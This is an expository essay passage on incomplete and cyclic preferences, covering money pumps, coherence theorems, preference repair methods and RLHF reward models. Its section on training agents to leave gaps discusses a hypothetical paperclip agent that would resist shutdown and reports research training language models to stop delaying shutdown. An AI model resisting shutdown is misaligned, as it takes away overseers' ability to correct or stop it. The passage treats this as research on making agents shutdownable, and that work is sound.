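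Someone who gives up the continuity axiom can keep all the preferences without giving enjoyment any weight, by ranking jobs by pay and using enjoyment only to break exact ties. Enjoyment would still count, but it would decide even less than it would with a tiny weight, because no amount of it would compensate for losing a cent. Unlike the coffee drinker's rule for near-ties, which could produce a cycle, this rule can't, because two jobs with exactly the same pay as a third have the same pay as each other.

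Having infinitely many concerns can cause further trouble for an agent. If the concerns can be listed, we can give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which are all positive and add up to 1. Some infinite collections are too large to list, and positive weights for all their members would add up to infinity. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, prove that an agent with a many-utility representation can always find one utility function that keeps all its strict preferences if the space of options has countable dimension, which roughly means that it can be built from a list of basic options. They also show that this can fail in any larger space. It doesn't fail in the setting Dubra and colleagues studied, which covers lotteries over any finite set of prizes, so an ordinary career choice isn't affected.

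The condition that a gain in one concern costs nothing in another also needs careful wording. Many writers express it by saying that the option is better in one respect and "not worse" in the others. Hedden shows that this leads to cycles when some options are on a par. For example, suppose a couple are choosing careers, each has no preference between law and the clarinet, and a small raise doesn't change that for either of them:

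| Outcome | First partner | Second partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | law with a raise | law |
| 2 | law | clarinet with a raise |
| 3 | clarinet with a raise | clarinet |
| 4 | clarinet | law with a raise |

Outcome 1 is better than 2 for the first partner and not worse for the second, so the rule ranks 1 above 2. It also ranks 2 above 3, 3 above 4, and 4 above 1. The couple could have filled the gaps in their original ranking without losing anything, but this loosely worded rule gives them a cycle. If the rule instead requires the higher-ranked outcome to be at least as good for the other partner, none of these four comparisons follows.

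Someone who wants to guarantee a concern more than a token weight has to state a preference that trades it off against something else. Suppose the person choosing a career prefers the clarinet to a dull but lucrative job scoring (11, 1). Any completion that keeps this preference must satisfy

$$10 - 6w > 1 + 10w$$

so the weight on pay must be less than 0.5625, and enjoyment keeps a weight of more than 0.4375. The original choice between law and the clarinet is still open.

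## Whether the gaps must be filled, with two friends and one pizza

The person choosing between law and the clarinet could fill the gap in their ranking in several ways, or leave it and take either career. Leaving it seems harmless for a single choice, but it may cause problems when one choice leads to another.

Suppose the person holds an offer of the legal career with the raise, L⁺. They may swap it for the clarinet, C, and then swap C for the legal career without the raise, L. Neither swap goes against a preference, so they might make both and end up with L when they could have kept L⁺. Gustafsson traces this money pump to Chang. It is a poor way to make money, because the person could just as well refuse either swap, and the exploiter may have only traded one career for another.

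### Paying out of caution

Gustafsson argues that the first swap is irrational anyway. Making both swaps is irrational, so at least one of them must be, and it can't be the second, because L⁺ is no longer available by then and the person has no preference between C and L. He adds that the first swap is irrational even if the person then keeps the clarinet, because the rationality of a choice can't depend on what someone does later. The result is a rule of caution that forbids giving up an option if that might leave you with a worse version of it and can't leave you with anything you prefer.

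A cautious person avoids the first money pump, but Gustafsson describes another designed for them. They start with the legal career, L, and get up to four offers in a series that ends as soon as they accept one. L⁻ and L⁻⁻ are the legal career minus one and two small fees, and C⁻ is the clarinet minus a small fee. The fees are too small to settle the choice between law and the clarinet.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Possible results of refusing | What a cautious person does |
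|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | C⁻ | L | either |
| 3 | C | L or C⁻ | accepts |
| 2 | L⁻⁻ | C | either |
| 1 | L⁻ | L⁻⁻ or C | accepts |

The person reasons backwards from the fourth offer. If they refuse the third, they might end up with C⁻, which is worse than C, and they can't end up with anything they prefer to C. So they would accept the third offer. For the same reason they accept the first, and they pay a fee to keep a career they could have kept for free by refusing all four offers.

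Gustafsson assumes that options someone has already turned down are irrelevant to what they should choose now, which rules out the reply that they should just refuse four times. He also assumes that if a small fee on one side leaves the gap open, some small fee on the other side does too. He grants that his argument would fail if it were irrational for people who are certain to follow a tie-breaking rule to depart from it.

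Gustafsson's conclusion doesn't require anyone to have an opinion about every pair of options in advance. He compares the agent to a calculator, which doesn't store every sum but can work out any sum when needed. His argument also leaves the person free to prefer either law or the clarinet, as long as they can compare the two.

### Two friends with vetoes

The researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell use themselves as the example in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They have to share a pizza, and their utilities are as follows:

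| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

They will get three chances to swap the pizza they have for one chosen at random, and either can veto a swap. John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, the friends have the same gaps as the person choosing a career, with pepperoni in place of L⁺, mushroom in place of L and anchovy in place of C.

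Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract. John promises not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

To put numbers on the gain, suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four pizzas. These are their chances, out of 64, of finishing with each one:

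| Final pizza | With vetoes | With the contract | With a randomised contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 |

The contract makes mushroom less likely and pepperoni more likely, but it also makes anchovy, which David likes, less likely. David still gains slightly in this case. He could lose with other odds, for example if there were many more chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni than mushroom for anchovy.

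Wentworth and Lorell therefore let the friends draw lots when they sign. In this case, John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of two thirds. The chance of anchovy then stays at 9 in 64, and the contract's only effect is to turn some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni. If David keeps his veto, the friends still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, but they can treat the two as tied because they rank both above mushroom.

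Wentworth and Lorell conclude from this that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences can always gain by adding preferences at random in the right proportions, so it has a reason to commit to doing so. Preferences are strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. If no three options are related in this way, the options fall into groups that a single utility function can rank. The agent would then have no further reason to change, so they expect incomplete preferences to become complete. Four years earlier, Wentworth had argued that an agent could safely keep the gaps in its preferences.

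But the gain depends on which swaps are likely. If the friends start with anchovy, they will only swap it for sausage, so they never hold a mushroom pizza that they could improve on. Any contract that changed what they ate would leave David worse off, so he would refuse to sign. Their preferences are as incomplete as before, but they would gain nothing by completing them.

Wentworth and Lorell list further difficulties. The friends in their example plan ahead when they sign the contract but make each swap without considering the next. Friends who looked ahead might want a mushroom pizza they both dislike, if many vegetarians were offering to trade a sausage pizza for it, and its value to them would fall as trading time ran out. If the two friends expected different offers, there might be no odds that suited both.

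### Who gives way

The friends agree that sausage is best, cheese is worst and pepperoni is better than mushroom. Three complete rankings without ties are consistent with these agreements, and they differ in where anchovy falls. Each ranking comes from maximising a weighted average of the two friends' utilities, for some range of weights. The last two columns give each friend's expected utility under the same odds as before. With vetoes, each friend gets 3.23.

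| Order of the middle three | Weight on David | Who gives way | David gets | John gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy | below 1/3 | David, on both comparisons | 3.06 | 3.44 |
| pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom | 1/3 to 2/3 | each on one | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom | above 2/3 | John, on both comparisons | 3.44 | 2.97 |

In the first and last rows, the pair adopts one friend's ranking. The other friend may still have a weight of almost a third, but that weight never changes which of two pizzas they choose. It could matter only if they were choosing between lotteries.

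With these odds, neither friend would agree to the other's ranking outright, since both do better with vetoes. But they might agree to a lottery. David gains from the middle ranking even if it comes with a chance of up to 1 in 12 of adopting John's ranking instead, and John gains from it even with a chance of up to 7 in 24 of adopting David's. So there are many contracts that both friends prefer to vetoes, and they disagree about which is best. The argument gives them a reason to sign one of these contracts, but Wentworth and Lorell say that they haven't established which completion results, and that "all we have left is a bargaining problem".

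A single person with two concerns is in the same position, except that neither concern has a veto. The friends' vetoes protect each of them from a contract that would make them worse off. Whether a person's weak concern has similar protection depends on how that person makes commitments.

### Whether any theorem requires it

Writers on AI had claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent risks following a dominated strategy unless it acts as an expected utility maximiser. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems they cited, found that none of them shows this, and argued that there are no such theorems.

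Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses, and neither do the later ones by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that an agent's policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities if no other policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. But it assumes that the agent can rank all the outcomes, and an agent with a gap can't.

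That leaves money-pump arguments, which depend on debatable premises about rationality. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity also uses completeness as a premise, so if agents may have gaps in their preferences, it needs another basis. His argument against cycles of strict preferences doesn't use completeness, and Thornley's objection doesn't affect it.

Thornley also offered a policy that protects an agent with gaps, which is never to choose an option if it has already turned down one it prefers. Someone who has swapped L⁺ for the clarinet will refuse to swap the clarinet for L. In the series of four offers, a person who has turned down C will not take C⁻, and one who has turned down L⁻ will not take L⁻⁻. Someone following the policy can therefore refuse the first offer knowing that they will finish with L or C and pay nothing.

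The policy never forces an agent to act against a preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and D. If the policy rules out B, the agent prefers A to B. The policy could force it to act against a preference only if it also preferred B to D. But then, by transitivity, it would prefer A to both, and wouldn't have turned down A if it had looked ahead. If an agent makes a losing series of swaps because it didn't expect the offers, we can attribute the loss to its ignorance instead of its preferences.

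Gustafsson objects that past options are sunk costs, so L⁺ should not affect a choice between C and L once it is gone. Thornley has a good answer as far as losses are concerned, which is that the agent consults the past only where it has no preference, and so loses nothing by doing so. The objection that the agent has filled its gap after all is stronger. After turning down L⁺, it will reliably keep C when offered L, just as if it preferred C. But if it had held C from the start, it might have accepted L, so its behaviour over a whole series doesn't show one fixed ranking of the two.

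*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) gives a more general reply, that agents can avoid these pumps by resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan. Some philosophers consider this irrational. Thornley thinks that hardly matters if the aim is to build or predict an agent, because sticking to a plan is clearly possible. That seems right. Coherence arguments tend to conflate what rationality requires with what capable agents need, and Gustafsson may be correct about the requirements of rationality even if capable agents do perfectly well without meeting them.

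The dispute is about more than the word "theorem". Since every theorem has assumptions, anyone could turn Gustafsson's argument into a theorem by listing all its premises after the word "if". But one would then have to show that advanced agents satisfy those premises, including the one about ignoring past options, and Thornley's policy is a reason to doubt that they will.

A critic might also argue that realistic processes are unlikely to produce agents with gaps, since anyone who can build one with a special rule for avoiding losses could more easily build one with complete preferences and no such rule. This may well be true, but it concerns what designers will find convenient and doesn't show that an agent with gaps would have to change. Wentworth and Lorell's own evidence from real markets is mixed. They note that most economists deny that a typical market behaves like a single agent with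 one utility function, and they ask why, in that case, nobody has got rich by arranging the missing contracts. Perhaps someone will, but for now markets seem to be an example of gaps that have lasted because the contracts are hard to write.

### Avoiding losses with the gaps intact

Thornley's policy prevents an agent from paying for what it could have kept, but the friends' problem is that they miss a gain. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen gives a rule that deals with both problems. The rule builds on one that the philosopher Richard Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015).

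Under Bradley's rule, an agent first eliminates every option that it likes less than another. It then eliminates any remaining option that it likes exactly as much as an eliminated one. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, is indifferent between coffee and cocoa, and has never compared cocoa with tea. They eliminate coffee, then cocoa, and drink tea. The rule works even for preferences that aren't transitive, as long as they meet Suzumura's condition for having a completion.

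Petersen applies this to whole plans and adds a rule for choosing among those that remain. The agent may follow any plan that no other remaining plan beat at an earlier stage. A person who has swapped L⁺ for C may find both C and L acceptable now, but the plan to end up with L was worse than the plan to keep L⁺, so they keep C.

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences can't force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Agents that follow the new rule are invulnerable when they know what offers are coming, whether they choose naively or by backward induction. Those using backward induction remain invulnerable under uncertainty, even if the chance of an event depends on what they plan to do after it. Bradley's rule alone isn't enough to make agents that use backward induction invulnerable. Petersen's result contradicts the claim that any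 agent with gaps must risk a dominated strategy.

An agent that follows this rule may not have gaps in any useful sense. Suppose the two friends know that they will share a pizza on two evenings, with the same odds each time. If they used David's ranking on the first evening and John's on the second, David's expected utilities would add up to 6.50 and John's to 6.41. If they used the middle ranking on both evenings, David would still get 6.50, but John would get 6.69. Taking turns therefore makes John worse off without benefiting David. Friends who can see every future offer, and who never pass up a gain of this kind, must in effect settle on one set of weights at the start and keep to it.

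Petersen discusses a worry of this kind, called trammelling, that an agent following the rule may come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen and Eric Chen reply that an agent's choice between acceptable plans isn't evidence of a preference. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it might equally have set out for the water. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that on this account all the trammelling happens at the very beginning.

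Both sides seem to be right about the mule. It has no preference, but from its first step it acts as if it had one. Whether the missing preference matters depends on whether anything unexpected happens later. If the friends didn't foresee the second evening, they wasted nothing by using different weights, because no earlier plan covered both evenings. Petersen proves that an agent unaware of some future choices never fully completes its preferences. If no new options turn up, none of its gaps closes, and if new options do turn up, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far completion can go.

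### Training agents to leave gaps

The usual methods of training AI systems leave little room for gaps in preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises asking people which of two answers they prefer without letting them reply that they can't compare the two. A person who can't compare them must still pick one, and the system learns from that pick as if it were a preference.

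Thornley wants to create gaps on purpose, so that agents don't resist being switched off. An agent with complete preferences is unlikely to be exactly indifferent between a shorter and a longer period of operation, and even if it were, any small improvement to the longer one would give it a reason to resist. A gap can survive such improvements. Thornley therefore proposes that an agent should have preferences only between possible "lives" of the same length, so that no improvement, however large, makes it prefer a life of one length to a life of another. Similarly, no raise could make the person who had ruled out no weight between 0 and 1 prefer law.

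In use, the agent wouldn't choose between lives of known length, because whatever it does, it might run for a shorter or a longer time. Thornley argues that it should then compare its actions separately for each length. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can allow or resist a shutdown:

| Action | If shut down early | If shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
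| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent allows it, because that gets the agent more paperclips for either length of life. It ignores that resisting makes the longer life more likely. Thornley says that such an agent's preferences are complete once it is in use. If so, the gap exists between lives of known length, and it leads the agent to give no weight to the chance of a longer life when it actually chooses.

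Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried this on simple agents that collect coins on a grid, in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended it to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). An agent plays the same game 32 times, and its coins earn a smaller reward each time it repeats a length. It can't remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as that length allows.

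Cullen and colleagues scored the randomness of the choice from 0 to 1. On new grids, the agents they trained this way scored about 0.75, while agents with an ordinary reward scored close to 0. They also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and then offered them chances to delay shutdown that came with a downside. Qwen's average probability of taking the chance fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. But Llama's training went too far, because the model also became reluctant to delay shutdown when doing so had no downside, and even when delaying would have improved its score for every length.

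The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that an agent gives up a lot for this safety. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he describes a game that ends after two steps unless the agent presses a button to gain three more, which would let it collect a second coin. An agent with an ordinary reward presses the button, but one that is fully neutral about the game's length presses it only half the time, even if the extra steps would lead to a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues report that their agents did 11 to 18 percent better than ordinary ones on new grids, but they measured coins as a share of what was available for the length chosen. That measure leaves out the loss Thorstad describes, the coins an agent misses by choosing a shorter game.

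Thorstad is right that the agent loses the coins. But the loss follows directly from the gap, since an agent that gave up its neutrality for a thousand coins would also have a reason to resist shutdown for them. Thorstad doubts that the danger of resistance is well enough established to justify the loss. An agent that can do without the extra coins doesn't need to fill the gap to get them, and it is up to the designers to decide whether they can do without them too.

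## Fitting a utility function to cyclic choices

An agent may be able to leave gaps in its preferences, but no utility function can represent a cycle, so any function fitted to cyclic preferences will match the agent's choices imperfectly. The strength of each preference, which the pizza eater's rankings left out, can then help decide which function fits best.

Suppose someone is choosing a restaurant for dinner with a friend. They would pay $4 to go to A instead of B, $3 to go to B instead of C, and $1 to go to C instead of A. They care mainly about their own enjoyment, but they also care a little about the friend's comfort, which adds $1 to the value of C and nothing to A or B.

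| Comparison | Own enjoyment | Friend's comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B over C | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| C over A | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The weak concern is consistent, because scores of 0, 0 and 1 for the three restaurants reproduce its whole column. The main concern is inconsistent, because on enjoyment alone this person prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. An exploiter could charge them almost $8 to go from A to C to B and back to A, and could charge just as much if they didn't care about the friend.

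### Changing the fewest comparisons

One procedure ignores the dollar amounts and changes as few preferences as possible. If each preference is an arrow from the better option to the worse, a feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles, and a minimum feedback arc set is one with the fewest arrows. When the agent has a strict preference between every two options, reversing the arrows in a minimum set gives a consistent ranking, known as a Slater order. The simplest way to find one is to go through every ranking, count how many preferences each reverses, and keep the rankings with the lowest count.

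As with the pizzas, this leaves three rankings of the restaurants: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The friend's favourite restaurant could come first, second or last.

### Dropping the weakest preference

If the amounts count, a natural repair is to drop the weakest preference in the cycle. Ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987, extends this idea to overlapping cycles. Like Haret and Wallner's procedure, it considers comparisons one at a time and rejects any that would complete a cycle, but it starts with the strongest comparison instead of the most entrenched one.

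Here the procedure accepts A over B at $4 and B over C at $3, then rejects C over A at $1. The resulting ranking is A, B, C, the same ranking it would have given if the person had cared only about their own enjoyment, so the weak concern had no effect on it. That concern decided only the preference for C over A, which the procedure rejected because of an inconsistency that came entirely from the main concern.

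If C's extra comfort were worth somewhat more, between $2 and $4, the preference for B over C would be the weakest. The procedure would drop it and rank the restaurants C, A, B, moving C from last place to first.

### Least squares

Least squares spreads the change over all the comparisons. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a version called HodgeRank for ranking things such as films from incomplete ratings. Let $Y_{ij}$ be the amount by which the agent prefers i to j, which is negative if it prefers j. HodgeRank finds the utilities whose differences come closest to these amounts:

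$$\min_{u}\ \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\big(u_i - u_j - Y_{ij}\big)^2$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ sets how much a comparison counts, and it is zero for pairs that the agent never compared. If the agent has compared all n options with each other and every comparison counts equally, each option's utility is simply the total amount by which the agent prefers it to the others, divided by n:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} Y_{ij}$$

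For the restaurants,

$$u(A) = \frac{4-1}{3} = 1, \qquad u(B) = \frac{-4+3}{3} = -\frac13, \qquad u(C) = \frac{-3+1}{3} = -\frac23$$

The order is A, B, C again, with gaps of 4/3 and 1/3. On enjoyment alone, the utilities would be 4/3, 0 and −4/3, with gaps of 4/3 and 4/3. The friend's comfort raises C by exactly 1 relative to both other restaurants, so the fitted utilities include this weak concern in full, even though it is too small to change the order.

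HodgeRank also splits the original preferences into a part that comes from these utilities and a part that runs in a circle:

| Comparison | Original | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | 4/3 | 8/3 |
| B over C | 3 | 1/3 | 8/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −5/3 | 8/3 |

Around the cycle, the consistent part adds up to 0 and the cyclic part adds up to 8, which is the exploiter's profit in dollars. The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the original amounts, 14/3 + 64/3 = 26, so by this measure the cyclic part makes up 82 percent of this person's preferences. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, and they think no ranking is reasonable when it is this large. The utility function still includes the friend's comfort, but it describes the person's choices badly.

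With more options, the location of the inconsistency matters too. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The ranking is then reliable between the groups but not within them. If some pairs haven't been compared, there can also be long cycles that contain no cycle of three, which HodgeRank separates out as a third part, called harmonic. Few pairs may be missing even when most ratings are. In a set of ratings released by Netflix, more than 99 percent of the possible ratings were blank, but fewer than 0.22 percent of the pairs of films had no viewer who rated both. According to *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015), a variant of HodgeRank ranked all 17,770 films from about 100 million of these ratings.

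### Why a consistent concern survives

The friend's comfort would have survived whatever the other numbers were. At the best fit, the derivative of the sum of squares with respect to each utility is zero, so for every option i,

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,(u_i - u_j) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,Y_{ij}$$

Suppose the preferences combine a consistent concern, with scores g, and everything else, which may be as inconsistent as you like:

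$$Y_{ij} = M_{ij} + (g_i - g_j)$$

Let m be the utilities that solve the equations for M alone. Then m + g solves the equations for Y, because g adds the same amount to both sides. If the comparisons connect all the options, the solution is unique apart from the choice of a zero point. The fitted utilities are therefore m + g, so fitting does not shrink the concern.

The rest of the agent's preferences may shrink, though, which makes the concern more influential than before. Suppose C's extra comfort is worth $2. The person then prefers B to C by $2, having taken the friend into account. But least squares cuts the main concern's gap between B and C from 4 to 4/3 and leaves the friend's 2 alone, so C ends up above B. The two methods that use strengths compare as follows:

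| Value of the extra comfort at C | Dropping the weakest preference | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| below 4/3 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| between 4/3 and 2 | A, B, C | A, C, B |
| between 2 and 8/3 | C, A, B | A, C, B |
| between 8/3 and 4 | C, A, B | C, A, B |

The proof works for any weights, but the fitted utilities depend on which weights we choose. If the comparison between C and A counts for far more than the other two, the fit puts C above both A and B by 1 and leaves A and B tied. This is the friend's ranking, with the person's own enjoyment cancelled out. If the other two comparisons count for far more, the fit puts A above B by 4 and B above C by 3, which is the same order we got by dropping the weakest preference. Coherence doesn't determine the weights, just as it didn't determine them for the commuter's probabilities.

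The proof also relies on squared changes. Jiang and colleagues consider minimising the sum of absolute changes instead, which reduces the influence of outliers. For the restaurants, the smallest possible total is 8, and different ways of dividing it among the three comparisons can produce every ranking.

The proof also requires knowing how strong each preference is. If the person reports only which restaurant they prefer in each pair, and we score each preference as 1, all three utilities are 0 and both concerns disappear.

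Using preference strengths also has a drawback, because least squares can reverse a preference even when there is no cycle. Suppose someone prefers A to B by 10, B to C by 1 and A to C by 1. The ranking A, B, C agrees with every preference, but the amounts are inconsistent, since the first two imply that A should beat C by 11. The fitted utilities are 11/3 for A, −3 for B and −2/3 for C, which ranks C above B. Someone who trusts the direction of their preferences more than the amounts would be right to object.

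### How the methods compare

With four options, the three procedures can give three different rankings. Suppose someone prefers W to X by 6, X to Y by 5, X to Z by 4, Y to W by 3, Z to W by 2 and Y to Z by 1.

| Procedure | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Changing the fewest preferences | X, Y, Z, W |
| Ranked pairs | W, X, Y, Z |
| Least squares | X, W, Y, Z |

Reversing the preference for W over X removes every cycle here, because each cycle includes it, but it is the strongest of the six preferences. The ranked pairs method keeps it and reverses two weaker ones.

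The pseudonymous writer niplav compared the first and last of these procedures in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*. To make the comparison fair, niplav ran least squares with every preference counting as 1, regardless of its strength. For five options, niplav had a computer go through all 33,554,432 possible patterns of preference, including those with gaps and ties.

| | Fewest changes | Least squares |
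|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | NP-hard | grows with the cube of the number of options |
| Equally near repairs, on average | 9.43 | one ranking, which may have ties |
| Patterns with a single nearest repair | 9.853 percent | all |
| Consistent parts preserved, on average | 0.969 | 0.932 |

Five options have 120 strict rankings. The procedure that makes the fewest changes rules out most of them but usually leaves several. The average number left roughly doubles with each extra option, reaching about 36 in a sample of patterns with seven options, and niplav conjectures that it grows without limit. Missing preferences account for some of these ties. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, an earlier draft by niplav, gives an example with seven options, a cycle of five and only seven preferences, which has 49 nearest repairs. More than half of them come from breaking the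 cycle at one particular point, because that leaves the most freedom in ranking the two options outside the cycle.

The last row of the table concerns agents that are inconsistent overall but consistent about some of their options, such as someone who can rank fruit and can rank cheese but gets confused when comparing fruit with cheese. For each of the largest groups that the agent ranks consistently, niplav measured how often the repairs kept the agent's ranking. Changing the fewest preferences kept these rankings slightly more often with five options, and the difference was larger in samples with seven (0.932 against 0.831).

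The comparison favors least squares more than it appears to, because it counts a tie as preserving a preference in either direction. For a cycle of three, least squares makes all the options equal and gets a perfect score of 1, whereas changing one preference gets 2/3. But a pizza eater who became indifferent among all three pizzas would probably not say that their preferences had been preserved.

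niplav shows that no procedure can preserve all the consistent parts of an agent's preferences and always return a manageable number of rankings. Suppose an agent has k separate cycles of three options, and prefers everything in the first cycle to everything in the second, and so on. Each of the largest consistent parts of its preferences includes one preference from each cycle, so there are $3^k$ of them. But a single ranking can agree with at most two preferences in each cycle, so it can contain at most $2^k$ of these parts. Preserving every part in at least one ranking therefore takes at least $(3/2)^k$ rankings, which means at least 58 for ten cycles. niplav also looked for a way to repair inconsistent preferences over lotteries in general, but didn't find one.

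### Reward models

Developers of language models fit utility functions to inconsistent choices routinely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a language model. A second model, called the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give every answer a score, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the standard reward model follows a formula from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the probability that someone prefers y to z is

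$$P(y \succ z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}$$

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Like any utility function, these scores can't reproduce a cycle.

A group can have cyclic preferences even if all its members are consistent, as Condorcet's committee did. Suppose 45 percent of the people comparing answers rank them A > B > C, 20 percent B > C > A, 25 percent C > A > B, and 10 percent C > B > A. Then 70 percent prefer A to B, 65 percent prefer B to C, and 55 percent prefer C to A. These majorities have margins of 40, 30 and 10 points, in the same proportions as the amounts for the restaurants. The reward model's best-fitting scores put A above B by about 0.27 and B above C by about 0.07, a ratio of four to one, as with least squares. With these scores, the model predicts that about 57 percent prefer A to B, 52 percent prefer B to C, and 58 percent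 prefer A to C, although 55 percent actually prefer C to A.

The two methods agree on the order for a reason. If the data cover every pair equally and each answer can have any score, then at the best fit

$$\sum_{z} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}} = \sum_{z} P(y \succ z)$$

for every answer y, where the probabilities on the right are the real ones. The left side rises with r(y), so an answer gets a higher score exactly when it has a higher average chance of beating the others. This average is called the Borda score, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Here it is 57.5 percent for A, 47.5 for B and 45 for C. Least squares also ranks by Borda score when the data are complete and $Y_{ij}$ is the margin of the majority. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's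 work in 1929.

### What happens to minority preferences

In a group, a minority's view can have the same role as a weak concern. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what Borda scoring implies for RLHF and describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from poorer families. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, which slightly benefits most users but badly harms those who needed the information.

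Suppose 80 percent of users prefer an answer without the grants by 1 unit of utility, and the other 20 percent prefer an answer that mentions them by 10. On average, mentioning the grants is better by 1.2 units. But the comparisons record only that 80 percent prefer the other answer, not how strongly each user prefers one, so the reward model scores mentioning the grants lower by ln 4, or about 1.39. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that least squares would recover the average utility if people reported utilities instead of choices.

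Training the language model can then remove what remains of the minority's view. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results, where β measures how hard the developers push for a high score. If the two answers were equally likely at first, the odds against mentioning the grants become $4^\beta$ to 1. At β = 1, the chatbot mentions them 20 percent of the time, which matches the share of users who want this. At β = 5, it mentions them about once in a thousand answers, even with the same reward model.

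Some developers replace each set of votes with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fitted scores then rank answers by how many majority contests they win. In the cycle of three, each answer wins one contest, so all three tie, although one majority was 70 percent and another 55.

Borda scores also depend on which other answers are in the data, and a language model may produce many versions of the same answer. If the candidates include a paraphrase of A that people like exactly as much as A, C's average chance of winning rises to 48 percent and B's falls to 42 percent, so C overtakes B even though no one's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

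Real reward models calculate scores from features that many answers share, so changing one answer's score changes others too. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of features can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second. This happens when getting the unanimous comparison right would make the model fit many other comparisons worse. The restaurant example avoided this problem because each restaurant had its own utility. If the utility had to depend only on price and food, it could not have reflected the friend's comfort, however much data there was.

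### Learning preferences without a single utility

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, show that when no majority vote is tied, a reward model can rank every pair of answers as the majority does if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. They also prove that the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows, assuming that each person draws a ranking at random and no answer is overwhelmingly more popular than the rest.

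That assumption matters because people who compare answers to a factual question mostly agree. The theorem also only requires a cycle somewhere among the answers, and a cycle among three mediocre ones does little harm. For three answers, Liu and colleagues find that about 6 percent of the possible mixtures of rankings produce a cycle. The theorem gives good reason to expect some misfit in any large set of comparisons, but it doesn't show how bad the misfit will be.

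*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and several other papers respond by estimating the probability that people prefer one answer to another, without assuming that this probability comes from scores. The best-known method of this kind, Nash learning from human feedback, treats training as a game in which two language models each try to produce the answer that people would prefer to the other's. The solution is a probability distribution over answers that no rival distribution can beat more than half the time. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) applies the idea to language models.

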